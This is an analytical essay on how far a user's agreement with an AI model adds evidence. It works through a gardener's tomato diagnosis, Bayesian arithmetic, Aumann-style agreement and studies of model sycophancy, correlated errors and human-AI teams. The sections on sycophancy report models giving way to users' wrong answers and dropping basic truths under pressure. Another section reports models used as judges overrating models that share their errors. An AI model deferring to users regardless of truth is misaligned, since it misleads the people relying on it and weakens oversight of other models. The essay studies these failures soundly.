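Duddy (2013), in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, shows that the theorem also fails to apply when testimonies agree on incidental details. The earlier example, with ten suspects and witnesses who are nine times as likely to lie as to tell the truth, can illustrate this. Suppose that the culprit wore a football shirt with a two-digit number, that truthful witnesses saw it, and that liars make one up. One witness says that it was Smith, wearing number 47. This report is still worthless, with a ratio of 1. A second witness, who has never met the first, says the same. Two truthful witnesses were certain to give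 the same number, but two liars had only one chance in a hundred of doing so. The ratio for the two reports together is therefore 100, and the probability that Smith is guilty rises from 0.1 to 0.92.

BonJour's intuition is correct here, even by the strict definition of credibility. The theorem doesn't apply because the reports are not conditionally independent. If Smith is guilty, one witness reporting "47" makes the other more likely to report it too, since both may have seen the same shirt. The agreement is evidence only if there is some chance that the witnesses saw the crime. If all of them were certain to be inventing their stories, matching numbers would be a coincidence.

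However, a matching detail is weak evidence if the second source could have got it from the first. The replies' remarks about wet weather and sandy soil were general ones about how plants come to lack magnesium. Nobody who made them had seen the gardener's garden, though she may be impressed by how well they fit it.

### Agreement as something to explain

Poston attributes the problem to the use of probability theory. He instead models the witnesses with Thagard's method of counting satisfied constraints. A report from one witness of unknown reliability has two rival explanations, that the witness is truthful or misleading. Each explanation satisfies two constraints, so the report supports neither over the other.

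With a second witness, we must also explain why the two reports agree and why nobody has observed any contact between the witnesses. Poston's model now also includes the hypotheses that the witnesses are independent and that they are colluding. By his count, the best choice is to accept that both are truthful and independent, which satisfies 12 constraints. This result matches BonJour's view that two agreeing reports support a claim that one report alone does not.

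The margin is narrow, though, because accepting that both witnesses are misleading and colluding satisfies 11 constraints by the same count. The difference comes entirely from the lack of observed contact, which independence explains and collusion does not. In the gardener's case there was contact, because the model's reply continued a text that already contained her suspicion. Collusion does explain contact, so with that change it satisfies 12 constraints and independence satisfies 11. So even on a theory designed to favour coherence, her agreement with the model doesn't support the diagnosis.

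Poston thinks the theorem goes wrong by holding each witness's credibility fixed. When two strangers independently give the same surprising account, people trust both of them more. He argues rightly that this is rational, but probability theory can allow for it. A stranger who might be reliable and might only be guessing is somewhat more likely to report something if it is true than if it is false. That stranger's ratio is therefore above 1 from the start, so being unsure how reliable someone is differs from giving them no credibility.

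### A model that sometimes copies

The same arithmetic shows how much the gardener's agreement with the model raises the probability of a magnesium shortage. Suppose three in ten yellowing tomato plants in gardens like hers are short of magnesium, so she starts from a probability of 0.3. Judging by eye, she says "magnesium" 80 per cent of the time if that is the cause and 30 per cent of the time if it is not. Her own verdict of "magnesium" multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, which raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.53.

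Now suppose the model is as accurate as she is. If its diagnosis is conditionally independent of hers, agreement multiplies the odds by 2.7 again, and the probability rises from 0.53 to 0.75. But suppose the model repeats her diagnosis in 60 per cent of cases and makes its own only in the other 40 per cent. After she has said "magnesium", it agrees with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92 if she is right, and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72 if she is wrong. Agreement then multiplies the odds by only about 1.3, and the probability rises from 0.53 to 0.59.

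| How often the model copies | Likelihood ratio of its agreement | Probability if it agrees | Probability if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.67 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 30% of the time | 1.69 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| 60% of the time | 1.28 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| 90% of the time | 1.05 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Always | 1.00 | 0.53 | never happens |

Copying makes the model's agreement weaker evidence, but the last column stays the same because the model can disagree only when it isn't copying. If it copies 60 per cent of the time, it disagrees with probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 when she is right and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 when she is wrong. The 0.4 cancels in the ratio of these probabilities, so the ratio is the same as for an independent judge.

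She will rarely hear that dissent, because the 60 per cent copier would agree with her about 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 57 per cent for an independent model. Most of her conversations with the copier should make her slightly more confident, and an occasional one would give her good reason to change her mind. If she treated the copier as independent, she would end most conversations with a confidence of 0.75 when it should be 0.59.

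These figures are made up, and real rates of copying vary with the model and the question. The result about dissent also depends on how the example describes copying. If developers had trained a model to raise objections just to appear critical, its disagreement would be weaker evidence too. Two sources can also be dependent without either copying the other. The gardener got the idea of magnesium from an article, and if that article was also in the model's training text, a mistake in it could have misled both.

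Olsson cites a proof by the reliabilist Alvin Goldman that witnesses who merely copy others add nothing to the probability of what they report. Goldman had in mind cases such as a guru whose followers, whom he called non-discriminating reflectors, repeat whatever the guru says. The followers are sure to agree whether the guru is right or wrong, so each has a ratio of 1, and adding more of them doesn't make the claim more probable.

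Followers who sometimes disagree with the guru can add evidence for a claim, even if they would never have thought of it themselves. Suppose a follower checks each of the guru's claims, and repeats 80 per cent of the true ones and 30 per cent of the false ones. This follower's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 2.7, as would the agreement of an independent judge with the same rates. A model's agreement is likewise evidence even if the gardener was the one who brought up magnesium, provided that the model would probably have replied differently if she had been wrong.

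### When both should become more confident

So far each source has given only a verdict, but two people who compare notes often also know how confident the other is. If both are 80 per cent sure of something, it seems natural for them to stay at 80 per cent, since they have found no disagreement. Any rule that averages their confidence gives this result.

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, argue that when two people learn how confident the other is in a claim, it can be rational for both to become more confident than either was before. They call this synergy. Suppose both start at 0.5 and each reaches 0.8 on separate evidence. Each person's evidence has multiplied the odds by 4, so both pieces together would multiply them by 16, which gives a probability of 0.94. Even a less confident partner can help. If one is at 0.8 and the other at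 0.6, both should move to 0.86, because 0.6 is still above the 0.5 they started from. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Updating on the evidence of others*, credit Franz Dietrich with showing that, for opinions about objective chances, this method in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own.

If they start somewhere other than 0.5, they have to divide by the starting odds once, because otherwise they count the starting point twice:

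combined odds = first person's odds × second person's odds ÷ starting odds

The two separate verdicts about the tomatoes follow this rule. The gardener's judgement and the model's would each give 0.53 alone, and from a starting probability of 0.3 they combine to 0.75. The starting point can even reverse the effect of agreement. Suppose two growers both began at 0.9, and each has since seen something that brought them down to 0.8. Their combined odds are 4 × 4 ÷ 9, which gives a probability of 0.64, so both should become less confident even though they agree exactly.

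All of this requires the two sources to have separate evidence. Two people who reach 0.8 by reading the same laboratory report should stay at 0.8, because there is only one report. If the model's reply gave a 0.8 probability of a magnesium shortage, the gardener couldn't treat that as a second observation of the leaves, because the model's information about her plants came from what she typed. The figure could still reflect some botany she didn't know, such as how often plants with those symptoms lack magnesium, and this would be a reason to move towards it. To find out how much of this is new to her, she would have to ask what the figure was based on.

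## How independent a model's judgement is of the user's

How much the model's agreement supports the gardener's belief depends on where that agreement came from. The model may have followed her own suggestion, repeated an article she had already read, or made a mistake that most other models would make too. Some philosophers would first ask whether she and the model are two sources at all.

### One reasoner or two

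Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a mind can extend beyond the body. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler 2025) retells their main example, in which two people are going to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he carries everywhere to record important information. Clark and Chalmers think the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and is therefore part of his memory. *Extended active inference* quotes their general rule that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if we would call it thinking without hesitation had it happened inside the head.

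If the model were part of the gardener's mind in this sense, its agreement would be like Otto reading the same page twice. He would find the same address but gain no new evidence that the museum is there.

The model should arguably be included too, because her phone is always with her, she consults the model about every plant that looks ill, and it may store her earlier conversations. *Transforming Agency* (2024) argues that language models extend human agency more intimately than any earlier tool. Someone writing with pen and paper remains at the centre of the activity, whereas a model can also finish her thought for her.

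*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that a model someone uses well is "consulted, not extended", meaning that it isn't part of the person's mind. One of Clark and Chalmers's conditions is that the person endorses the information automatically, as Otto does when he relies on his notebook without fact-checking it. People should check what a model produces, so a careful user doesn't meet this condition. But a gardener who accepted every reply without thinking would meet it, so the same model could be part of one person's mind and not another's.

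According to Osler, how far a person's thinking spreads into a tool depends on factors such as how much they trust it, how personal it is and how constantly they use it. Osler thinks chatbots are unusual because they can be a tool like the notebook but can also seem like another person, who can confirm what the user believes in a way that no notebook can.

The gardener doesn't have to decide whether she and the model form one mind or two. Osler describes long-married couples who remember an event together, each adding details and correcting the other. Even if their remembering is a single process, it draws on two memories, because both of them were there. A person alone can also check one sense against another, for example by feeling a stick that looks bent in water. So the model could be a useful check on the gardener even if it is part of her mind, but it would be useless as one if it copied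 her, even if it were entirely separate.

### How often models follow the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user regardless of what is true. Researchers usually measure it by asking a model the same question with and without the user's opinion and counting how often the answer changes. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) does this with eleven commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra. It replays a conversation to each model twice, changing only the user's line, so nothing else in the text can explain a difference in the answers.

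How often models switch to the user's answer varies widely, even between models from the same company. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four recent models hard multiple-choice questions and added a remark in which the user favoured an answer the model had not chosen. The user suggested a tempting wrong answer to half the questions, which the model had got right, and the right answer to the other half, which it had got wrong. Claude Opus 5 switched to the user's answer 21 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 78 per cent.

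These rates greatly affect how strongly a model's agreement supports the user's answer. Suppose a model would answer 80 per cent of a set of questions correctly on its own, switches to the user's answer at the same rate whether the user is right or wrong, and never makes the user's mistake independently. At a switching rate of 21 per cent, it agrees with a correct user 84 per cent of the time and with a mistaken one 21 per cent of the time, so its agreement multiplies the odds that the user is right by 4. At a switching rate of 78 per cent, it agrees 96 and 78 per cent of the time, so its agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.2.

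Anthropic, which makes both models, reported that sycophancy was "markedly improved" in Sonnet 5 compared with its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. That may well be true. Shapira and colleagues did not test Sonnet 4.6, so their results don't contradict it. Sycophancy also covers several behaviours, such as accepting a false claim, overpraising a poem, or taking the user's side in a family quarrel. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent sign that these share a mechanism, so the gardener couldn't tell from a single sycophancy score how a model responds to a mistaken diagnosis.

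### Whether giving way is a mistake

A user's opinion is evidence, so a model that changes its answer after hearing it isn't necessarily being sycophantic. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate sycophancy from reasonable updating by varying whose opinion the model was given. They asked models for the probability of some outcome, such as how a negotiation would end or whether people in a given country would find an action acceptable. They asked again after adding that a named third party believed in the outcome, and once more with "I" in place of the third party. A model that changes its estimate whoever holds the opinion may be treating opinions as evidence, but if it changes its estimate more for the user's opinion, the extra change looks like sycophancy.

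The table shows some results as changes in the logarithm of the odds. A change of 0.4 would raise a probability from 50 per cent to about 60 per cent.

| Model | Shift when a third party holds the belief | Further shift when the user holds it instead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |

About four fifths of GPT-4o-mini's total shift occurred when the belief was a stranger's, so a test that used only the user's beliefs would have greatly exaggerated its sycophancy. The smallest models, such as Llama 3.2 3B, shifted when the belief was the user's but hardly at all when it was someone else's. All of these models are old now. Atwell and colleagues also point out that a user who mentions only one person's opinion may seem to share it, so some of the shift measured with a stranger's belief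 could be sycophancy too.

Atwell and colleagues also checked whether each model's final probability followed from the other probabilities it had given. When a model had already changed its probability too much in response to the evidence, the user's opinion usually made the error worse. When it had changed its probability too little, the opinion tended to bring it closer to the right figure, which they call being right for the wrong reason.

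Shapira and colleagues go further and argue that following the user's false beliefs is mostly a failure of a useful ability, the ability to revise an answer given new information. The same wrong answer moved models much more often when it came from an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool than when it came from the user. When the user and an apparently reliable source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user. Telling models that only a private grader would see the answer, rather than the user, also made little difference. If models were merely seeking approval, they should have followed the user less when the user wouldn't see the answer. But the user still had some special influence, because an unsupported claim moved models more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

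If the two behaviours are closely related, reducing one may reduce the other. Opus 5 was hard to mislead because it rarely followed the user, but it was also hard to correct. It followed a source described as trustworthy only 27 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for Sonnet 5. Instructions not to defer to users also made models less likely to follow reliable sources.

Shapira and colleagues found the same connection inside two small open models. They set to zero 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed to sycophantic answers. The models then gave way to users less often and performed about as well as before on unrelated tasks, but they also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources when their first answer had been wrong. Other methods of reducing sycophancy may not have this effect, and Shapira and colleagues hope that better training can avoid it.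 Still, a low rate of agreement with users is not enough to show that a model has good judgement. *AfriSyCo* (2026) mentions one benchmark, SycoBench-600, that scores resistance to misleading pressure separately from willingness to accept genuine corrections.

A model's agreement may give the gardener no new evidence, though, even if the model was right to defer to her. She has seen the plants and the model hasn't, so her opinion should influence its answer. In the earlier example, her verdict raised the probability of a magnesium shortage from 0.3 to 0.53. Given her verdict and no other information, a reasonable model would make the same change and give magnesium as the most likely cause. If she became more confident because of this answer, she would be counting her own look at the leaves twice.

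She therefore wants a model that responds to her observations, and a good one should change its answer if she mentions the leaking water butt. But she should discount its agreement with her conclusions.

### Facts that ought to stay fixed

*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) tested whether a model's judgement is independent of the user's on five propositions that are beyond serious doubt: that two and two make four, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that astronauts landed on the Moon, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. The tests covered eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. In each conversation, the user put the model under pressure for twenty turns without offering any evidence against the proposition.

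All the models began by defending the truth, but each eventually gave way in at least one case, either endorsing the falsehood or withdrawing judgement. The newer ones generally held out longer and resisted some kinds of pressure that had worked on the older ones. Sokol and colleagues compare the propositions to Wittgenstein's hinges, which people hold on to even when they can't answer an argument against them. The models tended to defend the propositions only while they had a rebuttal, as though even arithmetic were open to debate.

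The experiment shows that such failures are possible, but not that they are common. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a failure at any turn where the model gave way in at least one run. They don't report how often this happened, or whether the model endorsed a falsehood or merely suspended judgement. They also didn't put people through the same conversations, so the comparison with human hinges is untested. The model may only be going along with the user, so a change in its output needn't reflect a change in anything like a belief. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the five propositions did not function as core beliefs under these conditions, which leaves open whether models have others.

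The gardener was not trying to wear the model down. But if a model can abandon the claim that the Earth is round without any evidence against it, its agreement after a long argument gives her much weaker evidence than its first answer did.

### Text that both have read

A model can ignore the gardener's opinion completely and still repeat the article that gave her the idea. A hundred websites that copied the article support the idea no more than the article alone does, unless some of them added their own observations.

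*ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) describes Digital Andy, a system that shows this dependence clearly. Its database holds the text of 58 of Clark's publications. When someone asks a question, a program adds the most relevant passages to the prompt of a language model, which answers in Clark's manner. Suppose a student has learned from Clark's books that Otto's notebook is part of his mind, and asks Digital Andy whether that is right. The system will probably agree, but the student has only consulted Clark again.

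An ordinary model's answers are harder to trace to their sources, and the dependence is a matter of degree. *Instrumental succession* describes language models as artefacts built from human thought, but no one has read more than a tiny part of that material. A reply about old leaves may rest on experiments the gardener has never heard of, or only on her own article, and the agreement looks the same either way. If she asks for the basis of the claim, she still has to check whether it is a greenhouse trial or her article.

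### Asking a second model

People who distrust one model often ask another, but different models frequently make the same mistakes, which makes the second answer a weaker check. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

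Even unrelated models would probably share wrong answers more often than chance predicts, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore uses a stricter baseline for each pair of models, based on how often the remaining models give the same wrong answer to each question. But the cause of a shared mistake hardly matters to someone deciding whether to believe an answer, because the second model fails to catch the mistake whether it comes from similar training or is just easy to make.

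Choosing a model from another company only slightly reduces shared errors. After allowing for accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer agreed more on errors, by two percentage points in one set of questions and seven in the other. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even across different companies and designs. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Better models make fewer mistakes, so asking a second one may still be worthwhile, but the remaining mistakes are harder to find by comparing their answers.

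Agreement between two models is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same errors. Suppose each model answers 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and fall at random on the three wrong options, the second model agrees with the first 80 per cent of the time when the first is right and about 7 per cent of the time when it is wrong. Agreement then multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 12, raising the probability from 0.8 to 0.98. Now suppose the models are just as accurate but tend to get the same questions wrong. When the first is wrong, the second is also wrong 60 per cent of the time, and it gives the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of those cases. The second then agrees with 36 per cent of the first's wrong answers and 90 per cent of its right ones, so agreement multiplies the odds by only 2.5 and raises the probability to 0.91.

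Asking many models has the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the fifteen had the correct answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions. If the models' errors were independent, a majority vote of fifteen models would be right about 98 per cent of the time even if each model were right only 75 per cent of the time.

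For numerical estimates, a simple formula gives the number of independent sources that *n* equally accurate sources are worth when the average correlation between their errors is *r*:

independent sources = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and a thousand like them would be equivalent to no more than 1.3. The paper gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for people in a crowd. At 0.2, three people are equivalent to about 2.1 independent forecasters.

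The contrast is probably too stark. Forecasters can have similar errors just because they are forecasting the same uncertain events. Two forecasters who correctly give every toss of a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads will have identical errors, measured as the difference between forecast and result, though neither has made a mistake. But this can't explain the shared wrong answers in the multiple-choice tests, where each question had a fixed correct answer.

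Having a second model mark the first one's answer doesn't solve the problem either. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues likewise found that judges favoured models similar to themselves. If the gardener pastes the first reply into a second model and asks whether it is right, the reply may also sway the second model's answer. She would do better to ask the second model the original question and compare the answers herself.

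### Asking before telling

The easiest way for users to make a model's answer more independent is to ask for it before giving their own. Every experiment that compares a neutral question with one containing the user's opinion partly tests this. In the cases where Shapira and colleagues' users talked a model out of a correct answer, they would have received that answer if they had asked the question alone.

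A model's judgement also depends on how the user phrases a claim. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) varied the phrasing while keeping the content the same. Models were substantially more sycophantic towards statements than towards questions. They were also more sycophantic when the user expressed greater certainty or phrased the claim in the first person ("I believe"). Rewriting the user's statement as a question before the model answered reduced sycophancy more reliably than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

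A question can still reveal what the user thinks. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 models, points out that ending a sentence with "right?" suggests the speaker already holds the view and wants it confirmed. The gardener's question in July revealed her view by naming magnesium. She could instead have asked what turns lower leaves yellow between the veins, and how to tell the causes apart.

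She should withhold her conclusion but not her observations, since a model can't take account of a leaking water butt that she never mentions. This is hard because, if she already suspects magnesium, she may describe only the sandy soil, the wet June and the potassium feed, which could lead the model to her diagnosis without her stating it. Writing down everything she has noticed before she considers causes would help. She should also use a new conversation, with any memory of earlier ones turned off, or the question won't be blind.

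A user who has already revealed her view can still ask the model to consider the opposite. *SWAY* (2026) tested a procedure in which a model first works out how it would answer if the user had implied the opposite, then gives its answer. This brought the measured sycophancy of most models close to zero. A plain instruction to ignore the user's premise did much less, and helped least when the user sounded most committed. On some questions, the procedure made Claude Haiku overcorrect, leaning away from whatever the user had implied. Its answer still depended on what the user said, so it was no more independent than if it had leaned towards her view. Anthropic noticed a milder version of this problem in Sonnet 5, which was less sycophantic than its predecessor but slightly more often a "wet blanket", meaning too discouraging or dismissive.

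Asking a model "Are you sure?" is a poor way to check its answer. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which that question alone could make models abandon correct answers. If the gardener asks it and the model changes its diagnosis, she can't tell whether it found a mistake or only responded to the doubt her question implied.

Her judgement also has to be independent of the model's. If she reads the model's answer before forming her own, her agreement with it adds very little, even if she asked the question blind. She could write down her diagnosis, ask the model without revealing it, and then compare the two answers. If she and the model both arrive at magnesium, she has better evidence than she had in July. But the model could have learned its answer from her article, which asking blind doesn't prevent.

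## When talking with a model pools what each side knows

A conversation could support the gardener's beliefs by pooling information as well as by producing agreement. She has information that the model lacks, such as the sodden soil beside the water butt, and the model's training text contains information that she lacks, such as what waterlogged roots do to leaves. Neither piece is enough on its own, because she doesn't know that wet roots matter and the model has no description of the soil. If the conversation combines them, she gains a reason to doubt the magnesium diagnosis, whether or not she and the model end up agreeing.

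Pooling evidence is the best case for co-reasoning, but it works only if the evidence passes between the person and the model. Economists and computer scientists have studied when that happens, starting with the case where people reason perfectly.

### How ideal reasoners come to agree

Suppose two people start with the same probabilities for everything and then see different evidence. Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that if their new probabilities for some event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on.

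The proof uses the situations that Ann and Bob's common knowledge leaves open. If it is common knowledge that Ann gives a claim a probability of 0.7, she would give it 0.7 in every one of those situations, so the claim's average probability across them is 0.7. If it is also common knowledge that Bob gives the claim 0.4, the average must be 0.4. But Ann and Bob started with the same probabilities, so the average can have only one value, and their current probabilities can't differ.

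In Aumann's example, two people have a coin of unknown bias and start out thinking every bias is equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. One gets heads and now thinks the next toss has a 2/3 chance of landing heads, while the other gets tails and thinks the chance is 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed that if the number of possible situations is finite, two people will eventually agree just by taking turns stating their probabilities and revising them. They may repeat the same conflicting opinions any number of times and then suddenly agree, because each repetition can rule out some of the possible situations.

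The gardener and her model are far from this ideal. They have no shared starting probabilities, neither calculates perfectly, and the model may move towards her opinion without inferring anything from it. Aumann noticed that people who respect each other's opinions often still disagree, and suggested systematic errors of reasoning as one possible explanation, but with a model the greater danger is agreeing too easily.

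### Agreeing without sharing the evidence

Even ideal reasoners can agree without using most of what they know. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, shows one to a user and types the result of the other into a model's prompt. Each must say how likely it is that the coins match. The user sees heads, and the other coin is as likely to be heads as tails, so she says 1/2. The model says 1/2 for the same reason. They agree at once, and neither would learn anything from hearing the other repeat "1/2". But if either said how their own coin landed, the other could tell for certain whether the coins match.

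Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis call such cases rare. Different evidence nearly always leads to slightly different probabilities, so an exact number usually reveals the evidence behind it. If both sides knew that the model's coin landed heads 51 per cent of the time, the user would say 0.51 after seeing heads and 0.49 after seeing tails, and the model could work out the answer. But this requires exact numbers and perfect calculation, and a person who says "about fifty-fifty" after either result doesn't reveal which one they saw.

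Two pieces of evidence are substitutes if having one makes the other less useful, like two photographs of the same leaf. They are complements if having one makes the other more useful, like the two coins. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) proves that if two people's evidence consists of substitutes, and remains so however much of it they have already shared, then when they nearly agree, they are also close to what they would believe if they shared everything.

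The sodden soil and the effect of waterlogging are much more like the coins, so the gardener gains little by comparing confidence levels with the model and a lot by describing what she has seen.

She also can't tell from the transcript whether any pooling has taken place. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in *Rational Dialogues* (2023) that almost any finite series of stated probabilities could have come from two perfectly rational people. The only exception is a series in which one of them claims certainty and the other doesn't immediately agree. In one of their examples, both people say 1/4 twice and then both move to 3/4. So even a long stretch of agreement doesn't show that two people have nothing left to learn from each other.

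### Protocols for people and predictive models

People and programs can't do the calculations that Aumann's theorem requires. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces perfect rationality with a condition that a program can meet. In its simplest setting, a person and a predictive model consider a new case every day. For example, the person might be a doctor who has examined a patient, and the model might have the patient's records. They take turns stating the probability that the patient will recover within a month, and stop when their numbers are close enough. Later, both learn whether the patient recovered.

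Each side must be calibrated, so that events it gives a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. This must also hold when we look only at cases where the other side has just given a particular number, whatever that number is. Suppose patients recover half the time when the model gives a 0.3 chance of recovery and the doctor replies with 0.5. In those cases the doctor's forecast is more accurate than the model's, with an average squared error of 0.25 instead of 0.29.

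The same reasoning shows why the conversation has to end, since the average error falls every time one side replies with a clearly different number, and it can't fall below zero. The two sides need at most about 1,000 rounds to come within 0.1 of each other on 90 per cent of days, however much information each has. If they exchange recommended actions instead of probabilities, and stop when each thinks the other's choice is nearly as good as its own, they need at most about 100.

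Over enough days, the final predictions also have a lower average error than the first predictions of either side, though any single conversation may still end with a worse answer than it began with. Collina and colleagues give a procedure that makes any model meet the condition, but they have to assume that the person meets it too. A model that copied the user's number would usually fail to meet the condition, because its predictions would be only as well calibrated as hers. The gardener has had one conversation about magnesium and has no test results, so she can't tell whether the condition holds for her.

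Calibration doesn't solve the problem of the coins either, since "1/2" is a perfectly calibrated answer there. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) adds a condition. Whenever some rule that uses both sides' information would beat a constant guess, some rule that uses only one side's information must also beat it, if only slightly. The coins don't meet this condition. Rules that just add or subtract points for each piece of evidence do, and the final predictions then do about as well, in the long run, as the best such rule applied to all the information both sides have. The guarantee doesn't help when the importance of one fact depends on another, as with the soil and the roots.

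People and models can tell each other the evidence itself, and in the case of the coins one sentence would be enough to avoid all this. But Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, found that conveying more did not always help pairs of AI agents. Each agent had a map of a small maze with half of the squares hidden, and together the two maps showed the whole maze. With two of the models tested, agents that passed on their full responses solved almost no mazes, although one of those models solved more than 85 per cent when it had the complete map.

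Shi and colleagues also had agents state a probability for each possible move. This worked little better than naming a single move, and sometimes worse. When they adjusted the stated probabilities using what they had learned from other mazes, the success rate after four rounds at least doubled. For one model, much of this gain came from correcting a tendency to favour moves up or left in mazes where the correct move was nearly always down or right. The models were small or are now old, and newer ones may well do better. Still, an agent, like a person, can receive the information it needs and fail to use it.

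### Following an argument instead of accepting a verdict

A user who can't tell whether 8,633 is prime has to rely on the model if a model answers only that it isn't. If the model also gives the factors, 89 and 97, she can multiply them herself, and her warrant then comes from the multiplication.

The gardener could get something similar from her conversation. Suppose she reads in a reply that rain, sandy soil and potassium feed affect the whole bed, so if they had caused the yellowing, all her plants would be about equally yellow. She knows that every plant had the same rain, soil and feed, and that the ones beside the water butt are much worse. So something else is probably harming those plants. She has her own grounds for every premise and can see why the conclusion follows, so it doesn't matter how reliable the model is, or whether it would have endorsed the magnesium diagnosis if she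 had asked.

This is the clearest way co-reasoning adds warrant. She had known all the premises for weeks but had not put them together. Once the model helped her do so, she had a new reason and understood it, so a foundationalist, a coherentist and an infinitist could all accept that she was better justified than before.

However, this requires her to have her own support for the premises, which she doesn't have for the claim about potassium. She also has to understand each step well enough to notice if it were wrong, and a step can seem clear just because it is well written. Long arguments are harder to check. If she has a 98 per cent chance of judging each step correctly, independently of the others, she has only about a 67 per cent chance of judging every step correctly in a twenty-step argument.

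Checking the steps is also not enough unless the argument is a proof. Nothing she learns later can undermine a correct multiplication, but the argument about the water butt would be much weaker if she remembered that she had bought those plants from a different nursery. She has to think about what an argument leaves out, which she can't discover by rereading it. If a model gave her ten reasonable arguments against magnesium and none in favour, she could check all ten and still be misled.

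This may be part of why explanations have disappointed researchers who hoped they would help people use AI better. Collina and colleagues cite mixed results in *Collaborative Prediction*, including cases where explanations misled people. An explanation that only describes what influenced a system's output gives the user no way to check whether the output is right.

### How well people and AI do together

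People who can reliably accept an AI's good advice and reject its bad advice should do better with the AI than either does alone, which researchers call complementarity. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) looked for complementarity in 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Across 370 results, the combination did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. It often did better than people alone, and it showed gains when the task was to create something, such as text or images, rather than to make a decision. According to MIT Sloan, combinations were also more promising where people alone outperformed the AI.

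These results are now mainly of historical interest. Vaccaro and colleagues searched for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, so few of them can have involved long conversations with a capable language model. But the problem they found doesn't depend on the technology. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70 per cent of cases correctly and a model 80 per cent, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, the results would be:

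| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 56 | 14 |
| Doctor wrong | 24 | 6 |

At least one of the two, doctor or model, is right in 94 cases, so together they could do far better than the model alone. But in 38 of those cases only one is right, and the doctor has to decide which. If she tosses a coin, she will be right in about 19 of the 38, and the team will get about 75 cases right. That is better than the doctor alone but worse than the model alone, a pattern Vaccaro and colleagues often found. To beat the model, she has to choose correctly in at least 25 of the 38. If she had also been wrong in all 20 cases the model got wrong, she couldn't have beaten it by choosing between the two answers.

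In *Human-AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller and colleagues (2025) combined 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians with the diagnoses of five language models for 2,133 written cases. Mixed groups of physicians and models diagnosed cases more accurately than single physicians, single models, physician-only groups and model-only groups. The Max Planck Society reports that adding one model to a group of people, or one person to a group of models, noticeably improved the results.

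Zöller and colleagues attribute this to the different kinds of errors that people and models make. Sources that go wrong for different reasons rarely give the same wrong diagnosis, so the right one tends to get the most support. Adding another language model helps less, because models share many errors.

The physicians and the models in this study never talked to each other, so the result is good evidence for combining separate judgements, but it isn't evidence that a conversation would work as well. The gardener would be combining separate judgements if she wrote down her diagnosis before asking for the model's. The cases also came with the relevant facts written out, while the gardener has to decide whether to mention the water butt.

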